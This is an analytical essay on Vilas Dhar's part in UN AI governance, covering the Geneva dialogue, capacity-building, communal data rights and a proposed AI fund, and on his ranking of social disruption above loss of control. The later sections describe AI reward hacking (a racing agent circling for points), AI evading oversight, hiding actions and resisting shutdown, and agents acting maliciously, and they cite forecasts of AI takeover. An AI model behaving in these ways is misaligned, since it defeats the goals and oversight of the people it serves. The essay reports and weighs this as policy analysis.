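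The dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, so most of the 118 missing countries are presumably now represented in at least one forum. Participants disagreed, however, about human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on international human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, left human rights out of its statement. The advisory body had treated human rights law as the foundation of everything else, so this is a dispute about a basic principle. Access to AI kept coming up, and EJIL: Talk! describes it as the subject most likely to produce real commitments.

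Governments chose to meet once a year rather than twice. The next dialogue is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation explains in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) that the dialogue's co-chairs must also look for "common understandings" on priorities, in time for a review of the Compact that September.

The link between science and diplomacy is looser than the advisory body wanted. The panel must present its findings at every dialogue, but Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, complain in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that scientists and diplomats still work on separate tracks. The two also want the UN to assemble a common safety baseline from existing standards and principles, which suggests that much of the standards exchange's work remains undone.

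The capacity network began on 5 July 2026, also in Geneva. According to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026), it has members from 19 countries and organisations, and a centre at Fudan led the preparations with counterparts from Senegal, India and elsewhere. The members plan shared courses and wider access to computing power and data. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies promoted the network. That office now does much of what the advisory body wanted from an AI office, although its work covers digital technology in general. The McGovern Foundation's 2025 grant to the office pays for closely related work, designing AI centres in countries that lack them.

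### Dhar's contribution

Dhar was one of 39 members, and nothing in the public record separates his contribution from the others', so no single recommendation can be credited to him. The body called its final report a "majority consensus" and did not expect any member to endorse every point, so he may not have agreed with all of its recommendations.

Dhar's own account is general and doesn't mention any argument he won or lost, or any passage he drafted. He told Imminent that the members came from fields as different as engineering and history, and that they were looking for principles that all 193 UN member states could accept. (He remembers 38 experts rather than 39.) He says he learned that people who speak very different professional languages still want much the same future, one that is better, more prosperous and fairly equitable.

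Promotional descriptions of him make larger claims but are no more specific. A World Economic Forum profile credits the foundation under his leadership with having "catalyzed a global shift in how civil society engages with AI". It lists the UN body among his current roles, though the body's term was only twelve months, and doesn't explain what he did there. His seat is evidence of his standing in the field, but not of his influence on the text.

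Dhar's views resemble the report's in several places. He argued for community ownership of AI in August 2023, two months before the UN convened the body, so he didn't get that idea from its meetings. But a report by 39 people about sharing AI's benefits would probably have included something similar without him.

### Public models for the Global South

Dhar wants governments in the Global South to pay for open models that other people can build on. In his 2025 interview with Context, also published as Eco-Business' *Q&A*, he contrasted this with an American approach led by companies and a Chinese one led by the state. His examples are the Chilean-led Spanish-language model and India's open-source models. He doesn't give either project's cost or number of users, so his account illustrates what he wants but doesn't show that it works.

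The advisory body's members similarly hoped for many small and medium-sized models that work together, rather than ever larger ones controlled by fewer companies. They also called for shared resources, including open models.

Dhar's comparison with India's identity and payment systems helps show which layer the state should build, but it is misleading about cost. A payment system mostly needs maintenance once it works, whereas a language model falls behind as private ones improve. Unless a government keeps paying to train new versions, local firms will switch to an American or Chinese model.

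The case for a public model is strongest where companies have little reason to make a good one. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises a brief on capacity that the scientific panel published in November 2026. The panel found that AI performs much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that in some of them users can get around a model's safety protections more easily. This supports public spending on models for languages such as Quechua. The case for Spanish is harder to make, because companies want its hundreds of millions of speakers as customers. A regional model might still answer questions about Latin American law or history better, but somebody would have to test that.

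Dhar thinks a model isn't enough by itself. He told Imminent how his foundation approaches a community that looks after a landscape at risk from climate change. The community needs the technical capacity to model what rising seas might do to its barrier reef, and somebody, such as a chief, who can gather the decision-makers and ask what they would do with the answer. The advisory body made much the same point about countries, which need people who understand AI's limits whether they buy, borrow or build it.

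### Who owns a community's data?

Dhar's most distinctive point about the Global South is that many communities there see data as a communal good, because the way outsiders represent one member affects them all. Western law, he says, mostly treats privacy as an individual's right to keep others from seeing what she does. He thinks rules for health AI will run into problems if they ignore this difference.

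If a company wants genetic samples from a village to train a diagnostic model, individual consent requires a signature from each participant. But one person's genes reveal something about her relatives, and a finding about the village could affect how insurers or officials treat everyone in it, including those who refused. On the communal view, the village should decide together and could ask for a share of the benefits.

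The advisory body's data framework allows for this to some extent. It proposes creating data trusts, in which trustees manage data on behalf of other people, and promoting shared collections of data. It would not create new data rights, though, so a village would gain a template for an agreement but no legal power to insist on one.

Communal control requires somebody to speak for the community, a problem Dhar doesn't discuss. His favourite example, the Argentine court tool AymurAI, processes rulings that describe domestic and sexual violence, and a victim may need protection from the neighbours and relatives who would share control of her data. The best arrangement is probably to require consent from both the community and the individual for sensitive data, so that a community can refuse on behalf of its members but can't override a member who objects. Dhar's remarks are compatible with this,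 but he doesn't name a community or propose a rule.

### Who would pay?

Dhar's public models and the UN's plans both depend on computing power, which is expensive and mostly located outside developing countries. The advisory body reported that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. This is a rough measure, since most such clusters lack the chips that advanced AI needs. The members thought it unrealistic to promise poor countries computing power that even the richest struggle to get, and aimed only to "put a floor under the AI divide".

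In July 2025, the UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* proposed a Global Fund for AI that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion. The report sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". Countries in the lowest tier have unreliable electricity and internet connections, little usable data and very few experts. Over two to four years, the fund would help a group of these countries acquire a minimum of skills, computing power, data and adaptable models, along with a national AI strategy. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

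All contributions would be voluntary. One suggestion is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. At those rates, raising $1 billion would take between $2 trillion and $10 trillion of transactions. The report cites Unitaid as an encouraging precedent. Unitaid, a global health body, has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets. That is roughly $130 million a year, so a similar charge would need more than seven years to reach even the lower target. The ticket charge also works more like a tax than a donation.

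Philanthropy can't fill the gap either. All of the McGovern Foundation's 2025 grants together would cover about 6% of $1 billion. The advisory body cites an analysis of mostly American foundations, which found that only 10% of their grants for AI projects on the UN's development goals went to organisations based in low- or middle-income countries.

The fund doesn't yet exist. In May 2026, CCG, a research centre in Delhi, and GNI, a digital rights coalition, were still urging the UN to take the proposal forward (CCG and GNI, 2026). At the Geneva dialogue, the South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) asked for financing and measurable progress, and there has been no sign of a launch since.

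Dhar said in 2025 that if societies don't get AI right within five years, they will set a very different path for decades. The UN took 22 months to get from the advisory body's report to the first dialogue, and governments have until September 2027 just to agree on priorities. If Dhar's deadline is even roughly correct, a fund that waits for donors will probably arrive too late for the countries that need it most.

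## How does Dhar weigh loss of control of AI against harm to societies now?

Dhar worries more about social disruption than about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an advanced AI system. He accepts that loss of control could happen, but he expects AI to harm people's work and their say over their own lives much sooner. He thinks fear of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) distracts from that harm.

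### What he has said

In 2023 Dhar called himself "an incredible optimist" about what AI could do for human welfare, provided that philanthropy and civil society stopped it from becoming just another source of profit. In January 2024 he complained about the well-funded people worried about existential risk. That September, he predicted in an interview with Politico that automation would force us to find a new economic model and that our basic assumptions about the world would shift within our lifetime.

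In his second Politico interview, Dhar was pleased that conversations had moved quickly from existential risk, security and governance to what people could do with the tools. The interview is undated but seems to date from mid-2025, because he mentions that Americans had just switched to Real ID, a stricter identity document. He also said of agentic systems that we "don't really know yet how to control what they will be able to do", which seems like a reason to keep talking about control.

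Dhar went furthest in acknowledging the risk of losing control of AI in WNYC's *The U.N. Talks Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a radio interview broadcast on 30 September. The host played a clip of Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose book on superintelligence is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares said that a good future is a narrow target and that nobody knows how to point AI at it. Dhar called this "a real and potential threat" and said that if we govern AI badly, he could "absolutely see a world where these tools get out of control". He answered the book's title with "if we govern it, we thrive".

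He sounds more dismissive in *Reclaiming the Future from the Algorithm*, an undated episode of the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's podcast What Next?. He says he isn't worried about an AI turning against people in 100 years. He worries about whether we can cope in ten years when millions of people feel "fully kicked out of a social contract" that had already failed them for decades. The producers' summary adds that uncontrollable AI is "the realm of Sci-Fi", though this is not a quotation from Dhar. Dhar himself mentioned "the science fiction of what superintelligence might be" on the radio, in the same answer in which he accepted the threat as real.

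### The argument

Dhar doesn't set out his ranking as a formal argument, but his remarks suggest one like this:

1. Loss of control is remote.
2. Severe social disruption is likely within about ten years.
3. Attention and money are limited, and fear of superintelligence uses up some of both.
4. So societies should deal with disruption first.

This compares when the two harms might arrive but not how bad they would be. A government can compensate people who lose their jobs, though it may do so badly, but nobody can compensate for extinction. A 1% chance that everyone dies amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. An unlikely and fairly distant risk could therefore still deserve a lot of money now.

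### Is loss of control remote?

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) uses a racing game to explain how control of AI could fail. Developers trained an agent to collect points in the game, assuming that this would teach it to win. Instead, the agent learned to go in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A far more capable system with a badly chosen goal could do much more damage, and might also infer that it can't reach the goal if somebody switches it off.

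Today's systems can't do this on the scale Soares fears, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says AI would need to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, resisting shutdown and gaining access to real-world systems. This partly supports Dhar, but it doesn't show that the danger is 100 years away. The Axios article also mentions recent cases of agents acting autonomously and maliciously, and the UN's scientific panel has already written about one of them, the breach of Hugging Face.

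Several people who study the problem think the danger is close. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that developers would make it safe. He sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). By November, Forbes Australia had reported that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

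The forecasters at the AI Futures Project also shortened their timelines in November 2026. Those who wrote the update all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Such AI could speed up the development of its successors, leaving less time to learn how to control them.

These are judgements, and Axios quotes the complaint that people who give odds of doom are offering "their gut feeling". Hubinger works for an AI company, and critics called his warning fear marketing. But Dhar's 100 years is a gut feeling too. He offers no argument for it, and it may only be a figure of speech. Even so, to rank the risks as he does, he needs some confidence that loss of control won't arrive in the same decade as the disruption he fears. That confidence is hard to justify when people like Christiano have moved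 so far the other way.

Some informed people still share this view. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, a September 2026 essay, Newport flatly denies that Anthropic and OpenAI can create superintelligent AI, but argues that trying does damage anyway. If he is right, Dhar's ranking is probably correct.

Dhar's economic predictions make it harder for him to agree with Newport. To push millions of people out of the economy within ten years, AI would probably have to carry out long tasks with little supervision, and employers would have to connect it to their systems. Two of the conditions on Axios's list would then be largely met. The disruption could still come without loss of control, because an AI that takes people's jobs needn't hide its actions or resist shutdown. But if AI were that capable by the mid-2030s, it would be strange to expect another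 90 years of safety.

### Is disruption near?

Some of the harm has already happened, so no forecast is needed to show that it deserves attention. The Dutch tax authority used AI-based risk profiles to wrongly accuse families of fraud and told them to repay large sums, which pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty.

Mass exclusion from work is a forecast, though. Dhar supports it by comparison with the Industrial Revolution. Investec's *Reclaiming the future from the algorithm* summarises his argument that technology shifted power then before society had time to respond. The comparison shows that this can happen but gives little evidence about whether it will happen by 2036. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, sets out three possibilities: AI could hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually or create new ones. It could also do all three at once.

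Tawil argues that it makes sense to start acting without knowing which of these will happen. That helps Dhar, who can ask governments to prepare for mass displacement without proving that it is coming. But by the same reasoning, uncertainty about superintelligence is no excuse for waiting to act on loss of control.

### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Dhar told WNYC that we could "get somewhere useful" if we brought as much emotion to harm from existing systems as we bring to superintelligence. Five days earlier, he had written in *The U.N.'s AI Turning Point* (Dhar, 2025) that "hype and fear" misdirect policy. He granted that each of the familiar scary stories, including the one about a machine that outgrows its makers, contains "a fragment of truth".

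Many people made the same complaint in 2023, after hundreds of prominent figures signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The later actions of governments and funders give it little support. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League called it "quite comprehensive". The same week, ten foundations made their $200 million pledge, which mostly concerned present harms. But three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November were on subjects related to extinction. This evidence doesn't settle the matter, because nobody knows what governments and funders would have done without the statement.

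Brookings notes that policymakers at the 2025 Paris summit moved away from existential risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI's opportunities, not its risks, were driving many political decisions in 2025 and 2026. Dhar had welcomed this shift in mid-2025, so it is odd that he still treated fear of superintelligence as a major obstacle that September.

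Public attention has since returned to loss of control. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post that accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and drew over 110 million views. Dhar's worry about attention is more plausible now than when he voiced it. His worry is less plausible when applied to money, at least at his own foundation, where no 2025 grant was explicitly for technical alignment research.

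### A better case for putting disruption first

Brookings made this case most fully in July 2025. It argued that companies weren't close to building dangerous systems and that resources were shrinking, so policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms. It cited a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. Progress since then has made that part of the argument outdated. The AI Futures Project now bases its forecast mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

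But Dhar can defend his ranking without claiming that loss of control is remote. Governments will have to restrain advanced AI, and they will do it worse if millions of their citizens feel shut out and no longer trust them. Dealing with today's harms also gives governments practice at regulating. Dhar told Politico that a modest reform such as digital ID would start to rebuild "a muscle of technology regulation", and a public hearing on a grading algorithm might do the same. Brookings similarly wants work on the misbehaviour of current models to continue, and thinks it could offer clues about later ones. On this argument, disruption should be dealt with first even if it is not the more important problem.

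Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) takes the opposite view, that all other efforts at resilience are "meaningless if humanity goes extinct". This is too strong. A family that keeps its home because of a fair appeal has gained something, whatever happens ten years later. The better objection is that time may be short. A government with fifteen years can learn on grading algorithms and then move on to the most advanced models, but if Christiano is right, it has about three.

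### Where the two concerns call for the same measures

Brauner and Chan (2023), who volunteered to help write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that present harms and extinction risk share root causes. Developers can't reliably make AI behave as they intend, and competition pushes them to release it too early. One health system wanted its algorithm to give care to the patients who needed it most, but the algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for need. It therefore discriminated against Black patients, on whom less had been spent. The racing agent went wrong in much the same way.

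| Measure | Against harm to societies now | Against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Check whether a benefits system wrongly refuses people | Check whether a model hides its actions or resists shutdown |
| Incident reporting | Notice the same error in many towns | Notice agents that break out of tests |
| Public technical capacity | Help officials question a supplier | Help officials check a developer's safety claims |
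| Slowing development | Give workers and schools time to adapt | Give researchers time to solve the control problem |
| Alignment research | Make systems more reliable, with little effect on job losses | Essential |

Brauner and Chan's recommendations include outside audits, public oversight of computing power, human oversight of critical decisions, more public money for research outside industry, and avoiding lethal autonomous weapons. Dhar asked for much the same on the radio, including red lines against AI controlling lethal weapons or deciding on people's welfare without human involvement. He also mentioned Current AI, an initiative that he hoped would raise about $2.5 billion for public AI capacity.

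Public capacity reduces the risk of losing control of AI when a government laboratory tests models. It may increase that risk when a government releases a very powerful open model, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The risk from open release hardly matters for the regional language models Dhar has praised so far, but it would matter if public models caught up with the most advanced private ones.

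The two camps disagree less about slowing development than one might expect. Dhar mainly fears that societies won't adapt quickly enough, and a slower pace would give them more time. He told WNYC that large companies use most of the power and water in AI to build ever stronger models, and suggested putting some of the time and attention spent on those models into using the AI we already have. He didn't call for a pause, which would have a drawback by his standards because it could delay tools that clinics and fire services want.

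The sharpest disagreement is over alignment research. "If we govern it, we thrive" assumes that a regulator would know what to require of a developer. Soares argued that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system do what we want, and a law can't supply that knowledge. Dhar conceded a good part of this when he said that we don't yet know how to control agentic systems. Governance could still help by forbidding companies to build such systems until somebody learns how to control them, but that is closer to Soares's position than to Dhar's.

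### The next five years

Dhar warned that societies have five years, until about 2030, to get AI right, and Eco-Business republished the warning. He reasons that AI's infrastructure is taking shape now, and that rights and values will be much harder to add once people have built a lot on top of it. His 2025 essay gives social media as the precedent. People assumed that governance could wait, and by the time they understood the consequences, "the damage was already done".

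It is plausible that some choices about AI will be permanent, but not all of them. Courts in Buenos Aires stopped the city's facial recognition system three years after it started, so a government can undo a single bad deployment. The concentration of chips, data and skilled people in a few companies would be harder to reverse. Dhar doesn't say which choices he thinks will be permanent, so it will be hard to tell in 2030 whether he was right.

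David Krueger, an AI professor who campaigns on extinction risk, also says on the podcast For Humanity that we have less than five years to change course. He roughly agrees with Dhar about the deadline but disagrees about what we most need to do before it.

The five-year claim fits badly with Dhar's lack of concern about the long run. If choices made before 2030 set the path for decades, they will also affect whether anyone can stop a dangerous system in 2045. Someone who thinks loss of control is 20 years away should therefore want to start work on it now, and Brauner and Chan point out that 20 years is little time to build complex global institutions. Loss of control is also the most extreme case of the lock-in that Dhar fears, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. In his 2026 article for TIME, Dhar takes a step in this direction by asking for public review of government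 decisions about the most advanced models, though the reviewers would still need a way to tell whether a model was under control.
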